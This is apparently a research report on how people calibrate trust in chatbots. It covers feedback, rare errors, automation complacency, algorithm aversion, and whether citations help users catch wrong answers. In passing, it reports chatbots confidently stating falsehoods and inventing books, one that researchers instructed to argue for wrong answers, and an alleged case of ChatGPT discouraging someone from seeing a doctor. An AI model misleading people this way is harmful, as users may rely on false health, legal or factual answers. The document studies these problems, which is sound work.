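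Some users know that they may have missed errors. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 187 ChatGPT users in German-speaking countries about hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. 68% said they had come across one, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected," one respondent wrote. The 18% who said no may also have missed some, because people can only report the hallucinations they notice.

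The survey included an example of a hallucination, and some respondents hadn't known that chatbots produce them. One wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". In terms of the formula, this person had counted many successes and suddenly couldn't tell how many of them were real.

### What happens when people do see the outcome

Ahn and colleagues tested whether supplying the missing feedback helps in two online experiments with 1,511 people in total, using a prediction program rather than a chatbot. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each pair would want a second date. They then saw the AI's prediction for the same couples and could revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time, more often than most people were without help. Some participants learned what had happened after each couple,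 and some saw a chart explaining the AI's prediction.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI's advice. Someone who first answered 40%, saw the AI's answer of 80% and settled on 60% had moved half the way. The researchers call this behavioural trust, but in this report's terms it is reliance.

Seeing the outcomes increased reliance by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments, while the explanatory charts had no reliable effect. So without feedback, these participants had relied on the AI too little. Although missing feedback can inflate trust, it can also keep trust too low, especially when people have their own judgement to fall back on.

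The improvement in their predictions was much smaller. Errors fell by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment, and the change in the second was too small to distinguish from zero. This was partly because feedback also made people's revisions more extreme. The share of revisions that went past the AI's figure rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from its advice rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People who had followed the advice on one couple and done worse as a result were more likely to go against it afterwards.

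A single outcome is poor evidence about a forecast. If the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of meeting again and they never do, the forecast may still have been sound. Even so, seeing ten outcomes changed how much people relied on the AI, but it did little to improve their accuracy. Feedback on factual questions might teach people more, because an answer about a tax deadline, for example, is either right or wrong.

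### Within a single session

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) tracked trust in a chatbot as 302 people wrote an argumentative essay of at least 300 words in half an hour, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. All the participants were native English speakers who had used such a tool in the past month. Before sending each new message, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the chatbot to support them in the task and how confident they were of managing on their own.

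Trust rose by an average of 0.111 points per turn, or about half a point over a typical session of between four and five turns. It couldn't have kept rising at that rate for long, because the average rating was already 6 out of 7 and would have reached the maximum after nine more turns.

Most individuals' trust barely changed. Park and colleagues classed 76.5% of participants as stable, and only 15.6% ended at least two points higher than they began. These increases came mainly from people who started with low trust, partly because anyone who began at 6 or 7 could not rise by two points.

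Confidence fell by 0.115 points per turn, about as much as trust rose. The three-task experiment suggests that both changes would push people towards relying on the AI. But an essay has no correct answer, and writers can see for themselves whether a paragraph reads well. Their trust probably rose in response to help they could judge, so the rise is weak evidence of whether people come to believe a chatbot's facts.

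Programming is a useful contrast because faulty code often fails in front of the user. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. It found that trust rose for 49% of them after a first lesson and fell for 17%. Over a longer project, trust rose for 39% and fell for 37%. The more even split would make sense if some students ran into obvious errors, although they were also attempting harder work by then.

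### Over weeks and months

Few studies have followed ordinary users for longer than a session. *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 who had little experience of My AI, the chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat. They used it however they liked for four weeks in 2024 and answered open-ended questions after one week, at the midpoint and at the end.

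Their trust changed in different ways. Some found it more natural to ask My AI things as the weeks passed and discovered new uses for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed inaccuracies, advertising or how little they knew about what happened to their data. Several said they would stop using it when the study ended.

Their accounts also show that some answers were easier to check than others. One participant said after the first week, "I could make a banger carbonara from what it told me." Another used the chatbot only for inspiration and ideas because "You can't verify that what she is saying is correct". Cooking the dish tested the first answer without extra effort, and the second participant seems to have understood that factual answers would not be tested this way. If many users avoid relying on chatbots for facts they can't check, they are protecting themselves fairly well without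 learning how often the chatbot is wrong. But the participants came from the researchers' own networks, and the study recorded what they said about their habits, not which answers they acted on.

A six-month study at a German university campus suggests that people's use of AI can grow faster than their ability to check its answers. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff three times for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 people in the first round to 22 of 23 in the last. In the last round, people were less confident that they could prove an answer to a difficult problem correct. On the hardest of four mathematical problems, fewer than half gave the right answer, and their belief in their solutions was about 35 points higher than their results. But the groups were very small, and people joined and left between rounds,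 so these figures can't show that any individual changed.

The largest project of this kind surveyed Americans six times between September 2024 and July 2025. *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, by Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues, documents the project and reports that data tracking AI use and psychology over time are scarce. Participation fell from 1,007 people in the first round to 434 in the sixth, according to Ehrhardt's conference abstract, *From Creepiness to Delegation*. If people who had lost interest in AI were more likely to drop out, the remaining participants would give too positive a picture of how trust develops.

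### Very little evidence on older adults

No study appears to have followed older adults using a chatbot based on a language model for weeks or months and measured whether they accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. The closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), 80 older adults held 473 spoken sessions with an AI assistant designed to support their well-being. They found it easy to use and said they would use it again, but the study lasted three days and did not test whether they could spot a wrong answer.

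*Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes much longer trials, in which older people with mild cognitive impairment and their care partners had a voice assistant at home for 10 weeks. Seven pairs also tried medication reminders over 20 weeks. These were commercial assistants from before language models, and people used them mostly for commands such as setting an alarm. Users can easily tell when an alarm doesn't go off, so their trust in such a device can follow its performance in a way that trust in a chatbot's medical advice can't.

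Other long studies focus more on companionship than on information. *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner* describes a study that gave older adults six weekly sessions with a conversational robot and measured their well-being. It also cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose trust grew as they disclosed more about themselves. But a person can confide in a chatbot and still doubt its answers to health questions. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, a review of research on robots that assist older people, leaves to future work whether people's initial trust lasts once the robot is in their home.

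Findings from students and online workers may not carry over to older adults. An older person who asks mostly about health gets less feedback than a student debugging code, but may have decades of knowledge to test an answer about their own medicines against. These differences would push trust in opposite directions, and no long-term data show which matters more.

### Does use build trust, or does trust lead to use?

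Surveys regularly find that heavier users trust chatbots more. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, found that people who used chatbots at least weekly had more than three times the odds of trusting information from them. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) reports a link in the same direction among 934 people. These findings could arise because using chatbots builds trust or because people who already trust chatbots use them more.

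Researchers have interpreted the correlation between use and trust in both directions. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) surveyed 115 people at a UK university once and called frequency of use "a key factor in shaping trust in ChatGPT". *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), another student survey, used a statistical model in which trust predicted use. A single survey can't show which leads to the other, because it measures both at the same time.

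Heavy users can also end up more trusting on average without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot, and 50 of them trust it at 8 out of 10 and the other 50 at 4. The average is 6. If 40 of the less trusting people stop using it and no one's trust changes, the average among the remaining users is 7.3. Usefulness could also explain the link between frequent use and trust. A person whose job involves a lot of routine letters has good reason both to use a chatbot often and to think well of it.

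Following the same people over time shows whether changes in trust go with changes in use. Polyportis, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, surveyed 222 Dutch students over eight months and found that their use of ChatGPT fell on average. This fits poorly with the idea that familiarity steadily builds both trust and use. Students whose trust changed also tended to change how much they used it. Fixed differences between people therefore can't fully explain the link, but trust and use changed over the same period, so either could have changed first.

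Klein and Utz, in *Tool or Social Actor?*, used four rounds of the American survey, limited to people who actively used AI. In every round, people who saw AI as a social actor differed from those who saw it as a tool in how credible they found it. Factors such as enjoyment and how intelligent the AI seemed helped explain the difference. But the data did not support the idea that a shift in a person's view led to a later shift in how credible that person found AI. The link between use and trust could also appear when researchers compare different people but not when they follow the same people over time.

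The best evidence on timing comes from the three-task experiment. Feedback on the AI's answers changed what people believed about it, and those beliefs predicted whether they used it on the next question. Trust and use therefore influence each other, at least when people learn the right answer every time. Some of the people interviewed for *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, likewise said that as they came to trust the chatbot, they used it more, until it became a habit.

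At home, the two influences could reinforce each other. A person who trusts a chatbot asks it more questions, doesn't notice most of its errors, and is encouraged by its apparent successes to use it even more. Nobody has shown this happening over months. Researchers could test it by randomly assigning some people to use a chatbot daily and others occasionally, then giving both groups answers containing known errors. If the daily users trusted the chatbot more but caught no more of the errors, frequent use would have increased their trust without making it better informed.

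## Rare errors

People learn how far to trust a chatbot partly from the errors they notice, and chatbots now make fewer errors. This is good for users overall, but the remaining errors can be harder to catch, because after weeks of good answers a user has less reason to look for a bad one and must check more answers to find it.

### How often current chatbots are wrong

Error rates have fallen so fast that figures from 2025 are already out of date. On real ChatGPT traffic that year, OpenAI found a major factual error in 22% of responses from its o3 model, but in only 4.8% from the thinking version of GPT-5. Peters reports in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* that in OpenAI's own tests on medical, legal and financial prompts, the later GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than the model it replaced.

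Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 recent models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a photograph. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The tasks came in families of four, an original and three close variants. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four right four times in a row, and the top five averaged 86%.

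If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular prompts. But a model that fails one prompt often succeeds on very similar ones. When one of the 12 best models failed any prompt in a family of four similar prompts, it usually failed only one and got the other three right on all six attempts. Testing a chatbot on a similar question is therefore a weak check on its answer to the question you need answered.

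How hard a task seems to you is also a poor guide to whether a chatbot will get it right. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models struggled with counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. Someone who photographs a medicine label may not suspect that the chatbot could misread it.

In 40% of failed cases, the answer was nearly right, either off by one or wrong in a single element. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their failed cases, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. An AI judge assigned these labels, and only to wrong answers, so we don't know whether the models express doubt more often when they are wrong than when they are right.

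These error rates don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one model had failed. Misread images caused 73% of the wrong answers. The models also had no web search, which many chatbots use to answer questions about current facts.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 ordinary factual questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and others gave the rules for one part of the UK as if they applied across the UK. A pensioner in Wales could therefore get more wrong answers from the same chatbot than a pensioner in England.

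Questions about voting produced more errors. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots and search tools. In October 2026, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote in the US midterm elections were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Results can look worse still for financial questions, which major models failed to answer correctly in 57% of cases, according to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026). Because these rates vary so much, users can't infer from a single headline figure how often a chatbot will be wrong about their own questions.

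Error rates also depend on how people ask. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories in February 2026. The best made one error in about 22 questions, and GPT-5 made one in about seven. On one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the researchers removed the answer options, which a real user wouldn't provide.

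They also added small false details to some questions, such as crediting a figure to the wrong organisation. Four chatbots that had scored 88% to 96% on accurate questions then scored between 19% and 70%. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the rates are dated. But a person who misremembers something and asks about it may get an answer that confirms the mistake, and they will find it hard to notice because the answer agrees with what they already believed.

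Small error rates also add up over a conversation. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) examined 12,681 claims that chatbots made in 1,448 conversations about 60 issues. It rated only 4.3% of the claims as doubtful or false, but about a quarter of the conversations contained at least one such claim.

### Fifty answers and no visible mistake

If a chatbot is wrong 2% of the time, and each answer is equally likely to be wrong, about 36% of users (0.98^50) would get 50 answers without an error.

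Most users don't notice every error, though. If they notice one in four, the chance of noticing an error in any given answer is 0.5%. Then 78% of users would notice nothing wrong in 50 answers, and 37% would notice nothing wrong in 200, which contain four errors on average.

| Error rate | Meet no error in 50 answers | Notice no error in 50 | Notice no error in 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.5% | 28% | 0.6% |
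| 5% | 8% | 53% | 8% |
| 2% | 36% | 78% | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 88% | 61% |

A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. With a 2% error rate, 53% of people who noticed nothing wrong in 50 answers would have received at least one wrong answer, as would 95% of those who noticed nothing wrong in 200. People count the errors they miss as successes.

The one-in-four figure is an assumption, and the true share depends on what the user knows. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a check of 50 real chatbot conversations. Of the twelve responses that contained factual claims, nine had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books attributed to real authors. Users did not always notice, and two preferred the option with the most mistakes. But one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing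 the chatbot until it made something up.

Real errors also cluster by subject and wording, so the number of errors each user sees varies more than the table suggests. Some users will go for years without a wrong answer, while others will get several in a week because they ask about a subject the chatbot handles badly.

Errors also take longer to find when they are rarer. If a check takes three minutes and always works, a user who checks every answer spends an average of half an hour per error found when 10% of answers are wrong, and two and a half hours when 2% are. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon, who show that employers must pay human supervisors more to keep them vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate.

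A more accurate chatbot can be safer even if its users catch fewer of its errors. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and users who used to catch half of the errors stop catching any. They would now accept two wrong answers per hundred instead of five. They would be worse off only if they asked more than two and a half times as many questions, or asked about matters where mistakes do more harm, though both are plausible responses to a better chatbot.

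### When a check is worth the trouble

Nobody can check everything, so the practical question is which answers deserve it. A simple rule is to check when

chance of error × cost of being wrong × chance that checking reveals it > cost of checking

Suppose two friends ask a chatbot a trivial question, such as what year a film came out. The answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, avoiding the embarrassment of an error is worth perhaps £1, and looking up the year would catch nine in ten errors. Multiplying these gives an expected benefit from checking of about 2p. Looking it up takes a minute, which is worth 20p if they value their time at £12 an hour, so checking isn't worthwhile. The chatbot would have to be wrong about 22% of the time for the benefit to match the value of that minute.

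Now suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The chance of error is the same, but assume a wrong answer does £5,000 of harm on average, counting pain and lost time as well as money. If a pharmacist would catch nine in ten errors, asking one is worth £90, while a ten-minute call costs £2 of her time. The call would be worth making even if the chatbot were wrong only once in 2,000 answers. For questions like this, checking would still be worthwhile after any realistic improvement in accuracy.

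The two middle terms, the harm an error would do and the chance that a check would find it, are easy to neglect. In the Florida lawsuit that Yarza Navarro-Schär describes, people around the pastor urged him to go to hospital while ChatGPT, by his account, discouraged him from seeing a doctor. Their disagreement was a reason to think an error more likely, and a wrong answer could have done him very serious harm. Asking ChatGPT again would have been easy, but a poor check. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts. Opening a cited page is a better check, provided the page supports the answer.

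The rule also shows when checking less is a mistake. Checking less as a chatbot gets more accurate is reasonable when little is at stake. But a user who notices only one error in four will tend to estimate a 2% error rate as 0.5%. Suppose the question is about a tax deadline, the penalty for missing it is £100 and a three-minute check costs 60p. The check is worth £1.80 at the true error rate, so the user should make it, but they skip it because it seems to be worth only 45p at the rate they have noticed.

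Few people can estimate these quantities, and the rule works better for types of question than for individual answers. Someone who could tell which answers were likely to be wrong would need to check far fewer of them.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

Long before chatbots, human factors researchers found that people who supervise reliable machines stop watching them closely. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this work in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that this complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

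In a much-cited experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), participants steered and managed fuel by hand at a simulated flight console while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. The system sometimes missed a fault, and participants had to step in. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four in five when it kept switching between high and low. People who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of them.

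Operators are especially likely to miss the first failure after a long run without errors, because they have not yet learned to expect one. Researchers call this the first-failure effect. In Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), the automation failed only once in a half-hour session, and participants were more likely to miss the failure when it came late. The crew of the ship Royal Majesty similarly did not notice when its navigation system failed.

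A chatbot user halfway through a letter to the council is more like the busy participants than the idle ones. Unlike a faulty gauge, though, a wrong pension age isn't obvious just from looking at it. Complacency can explain why a user misses an error they could have caught by paying attention or checking, but not one they would have missed however carefully they read.

### Looking for rare targets

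Research on visual search suggests another way that rarity causes misses. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searched pictures for a tool among other objects. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches for letters, weapons in X-rayed luggage, cancers in mammograms and hazards on the road. Training offers limited protection, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among those affected.

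The main explanation is a change in criterion, with little change in sensitivity. People who expect few targets want stronger evidence before they report one, and they stop searching sooner. This adjustment is sensible if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, because most doubtful shapes in a suitcase are harmless. It becomes dangerous when a miss is far worse than a false alarm. For a chatbot user, the "target" is a wrong answer, so the equivalent would be needing stronger signs of an error before doubting an answer.

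Lapses of attention also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and recorded when the participants' minds wandered. The researchers attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

Remedies for missing rare targets have mostly had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling several people's judgements usually reduced misses among people labelling data for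 AI systems. Pooling failed in one condition where targets made up 10% of cases and individuals missed more than half of them, because adding people who usually miss the target doesn't improve a majority vote.

This effect may well not transfer to chatbots unchanged. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report that it depends heavily on people learning whether each judgement was right. In tests with road hazards and blood cells, rare targets made people more reluctant to report a target, but only when they got feedback. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a target as targets grew rarer, the reverse of the usual effect.

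Everyday chatbot users seldom get feedback, so on that evidence the effect might be weak for them. However, Caruso and colleagues think feedback matters because it teaches people how common targets are, and chatbot users can form expectations about how common errors are in other ways. Months of apparently good answers could convince someone that errors are even rarer than they are. Nobody seems to have tested whether such experience is enough to produce the effect when people read chatbot answers.

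### Harsh reactions to visible errors

Older studies found complacency, but they also found that people abandon good systems after seeing them fail. Dietvorst and colleagues showed this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which reports five forecasting experiments. Participants saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both, or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, and so its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Anthis and colleagues, summarising this work, note that people penalised an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser for similar mistakes.

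People also rate a system much lower when they see it make errors. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants judged an AI meant to spot people in images for driverless trains. They gave flawless performance 94 points on average. The score fell to 73 when the AI missed someone who was hard to see, and to 51 when the miss was implausible. Even when the people were barely visible, participants gave only about 70. However, participants only rated the system and did not have to decide whether to use it.

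Dhuliawala and colleagues measured behaviour in a betting experiment and found that confident errors can do lasting damage to users' trust, though it took more than one. The system's stated confidence matters here because it is the one signal that might have warned users of an error, and a confident error gives them reason to distrust that signal too.

### Does noticing explain the difference?

These findings may be compatible if people become complacent about a system until they notice its errors, and then turn against it. Participants in the aversion experiments saw the outcomes, while the complacent operators were looking elsewhere. If so, a chatbot with a fixed error rate should produce either reaction, depending on whether users find out about its errors.

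In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this with psychology students. Each student answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the student. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

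The table shows how often students switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Correct answers shown? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: one the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: one the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: one the student had right and was confident about | Yes | 67% | 21% |
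| 3: one the student had right and was confident about | No | 38% | 48% |

When students got feedback, four wrong answers made them much less willing to follow the chatbot. Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the most convincing because its 420 students were randomly assigned to get feedback or not.

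Noticing errors matters, but the results only partly fit the proposed reconciliation. When errors went unnoticed, students' reliance on the chatbot did not grow over the conversations, but started high and stayed high. The experiments also can't show whether students became complacent and checked less, because they were not allowed to look anything up.

The evidence of aversion is weaker still. Aversion would mean abandoning a chatbot that was still worth using, and it is sensible to abandon one that has been wrong four times out of four. The students tended instead to rely on the chatbot too much. Each question had two choices, so a chatbot that was right half the time was no better than guessing. Yet after seeing it make two errors in four answers, students in the first experiment still sided with it 80% of the time on a question they were unsure about. On the earlier questions, where they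 felt more confident, its success rate in changing their minds fell from 77% to 54%. People seem to forgive errors more readily when they have no good answer of their own.

A fourth experiment, again with feedback, compared the chatbot with human advisers. Students followed the chatbot 83% of the time and the humans 65%, which doesn't look like a general dislike of algorithms. But a mixed record, compared with a perfect one, hurt the chatbot more than it hurt the humans, as Dietvorst and colleagues would have predicted.

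Students who got no feedback had some sense of how accurate the chatbot was. They rated the always-right chatbot as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale). They also resisted some false claims from the start. Across the first two experiments, the chatbot persuaded students in the first disagreement 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. The students felt sure about those early questions. On questions they were unsure about, they were no more likely to follow the chatbot when it was right, and they followed it despite their suspicions.

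Errors were common in these experiments, and a chatbot instructed to persuade is not typical. The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues is closer to ordinary use, but its lowest error rate was still 10%. No published experiment appears to have compared how well people catch a language model's errors at rates of, say, 2% and 10%. One reason may be the amount of data needed. At a 2% error rate, participants would have to judge about 25,000 answers to give researchers 500 judgements of wrong ones, compared with 5,000 at 10%.

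## Visible citations

If wrong answers are rare and read just like right ones, users need an easy way to check them. The most common one that chatbots offer is a citation, a link to a web page that is supposed to support the answer.

A citation can make an answer more convincing just by being there. It can also let the reader test the claim, but the link has to work, the reader has to open it, and the page has to be a sound source that supports the claim. If the page contradicts the answer, the reader has to change their mind. If any of these steps fails, the reader may keep believing a wrong answer. Researchers have also tested generic source labels with older adults. These labels can only add confidence, because they give the reader no page to open.

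### Trust in links that few people open

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) measured how much citations increase people's trust in an answer. In March 2024, 303 people each typed in about ten questions of their choice. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. The citations were bracketed numbers that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the addresses came at random from other participants' questions.

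Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. In a model that adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only about 0.13.

The researchers added even the valid citations after GPT-4 had written the answers, by running each answer through Google and attaching the top results. A "valid" citation was therefore a page that Google ranked highly, and it may not have supported the claim. The effects are also less certain than the published significance levels suggest, because the analysis treated 3,040 ratings as independent when each person gave about ten of them.

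Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment that spring, with 4,927 US adults. Everyone read nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. The 785 participants who saw references trusted the answers 0.09 points more, on a seven-point scale, than the 814 who read the same answers without any. The increase was larger among people without a college degree and among those who did not work in technology. It showed no clear pattern by age, though only 9% of the sample was 65 or older.

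References raised trust about equally whether or not they were valid, but the invalid version was quite mild. The researchers replaced one reference per answer and changed nothing else. The new link was broken in five of the seven altered answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant saw three altered answers, and someone who didn't click the altered link had little chance of noticing it.

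The experiment therefore shows that a single bad link does little to reduce trust, but it didn't test answers whose sources were all fake. Ding and colleagues came closer to testing that, because every address cited in their random condition came from someone else's question. People trusted those answers less than answers with valid citations.

### Sources that corrected people

Unlike those two experiments, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people accepted wrong answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight two-choice factual questions that most people in a pilot had got wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. Participants read an answer from a fictitious chatbot called Theta before giving their own. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its answers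 came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to check answers in other ways, such as searching the web themselves.

The table shows how often people agreed with Theta. The last column applies the formula for sensitivity (d′) to these averages.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | d′ |
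| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

When Theta gave only an answer, without an explanation or sources, people agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, because the questions had tempting wrong answers. Adding sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points when there was no explanation and by six when there was one. Real chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the six-point reduction is probably more relevant. Agreement with right answers rose slightly when sources were added, which could be due to chance, but the effect of sources on agreement clearly differed between right and wrong answers.

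Sources improved people's ability to tell Theta's right answers from its wrong ones, but only from worse than guessing to slightly better than guessing. Explanations mostly made people more willing to accept Theta's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Much of the apparent conflict with the two trust experiments comes from what the researchers measured. When Theta gave no explanation, sources made Kim and colleagues' participants more confident too, even when its answer was wrong. For those wrong answers, participants' average confidence in their own final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, and their rating of how well Theta had justified its answer rose from 2.81 to 3.90. But the sources also led more people to reject the wrong answers. If the researchers had used only ratings, they would have concluded that sources make wrong answers more convincing.

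The quality of the links also matters. Kim and colleagues took theirs from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The links were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate even when the answer was wrong, so participants who opened one could often find the right answer. In the other two experiments, bad links were broken or led to something unrelated, which gave readers a reason to doubt the citation but didn't help them find the right answer.

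The tasks also gave people different reasons to look at the citations. Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer to a question they probably couldn't answer themselves, which made them more like a person deciding whether to take a tablet. The other participants only had to rate what they read, which is closer to idly asking about a film.

### How often people look

Ding and colleagues recorded an inspection for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%. An inspection meant only that the participant had moved the mouse over a bracketed number and seen the web address, not that they had opened the page. In the five-citation group, 58% of people inspected a citation at least once, compared with 25% in the one-citation group. Some of that gap may be accidental, because the mouse is more likely to pass over a number when there are five of them.

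People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they inspected. Ding and colleagues interpret this as doubt leading people to check, but seeing the address could equally have caused the doubt, especially if the address was random.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how often users hovered over and clicked on references in nine chatbots as they were in July 2025. ChatGPT's references had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and about 12% for clicking. Despite these low rates, average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

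These figures come from only 12 undergraduates. The researchers had asked them to judge whether the answers were accurate, which should have encouraged checking, but the students had no personal stake in questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. People asking about their own pension might look more often, or less often if they are in a hurry.

Clicking was more common in Kim and colleagues' experiment, where people opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the rate was 64% among 16 people who thought aloud as they used ChatGPT. Thinking aloud in front of a researcher probably makes people more careful than usual.

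Participants in the main experiment also clicked almost as often when Theta was right (164 times) as when it was wrong (154 times). They had no feedback and didn't know the subject, so they couldn't focus their checking on the answers that needed it.

### What the page contains

Opening a cited page helps only if the page can reveal the error, and some links don't lead to a page. It is hard to say how often this happens, because Ouyang and Narechania counted dead and invented references within their quality scores rather than separately. A dead link gives the reader some warning, but the reader still can't tell whether the answer is correct.

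A link may work but lead to a page that does not support what the answer attributes to it. In medicine, 30% to 50% of individual chatbot statements may lack adequate support, according to earlier work that Suzgun and colleagues cite. Those figures date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better.

While preparing their experiment in January 2024, Li and Aral came across a Google answer that included higher spending and lower taxes among government policies to fight inflation. Those are measures against deflation, and the answer cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Anyone who opened the link could have spotted the mistake from the title. Yet inflation was one of only three topics, out of nine, on which references significantly raised trust.

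In the other example, the answer recommended a vaccine booster every ten years only for people aged 19 to 26, while the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. An older reader could easily have concluded that they no longer needed one.

Readers can't judge how accurate a chatbot is from how often it cites sources. In their February 2026 test on same-day news, Suzgun and colleagues told six chatbots to cite their sources. Gemini 3 Pro did so least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but ranked third for accuracy at 93.7%. GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth, at 85.0%. Across all six, citing and accuracy were weakly correlated (0.31), though six chatbots are too few to rule out a real relationship.

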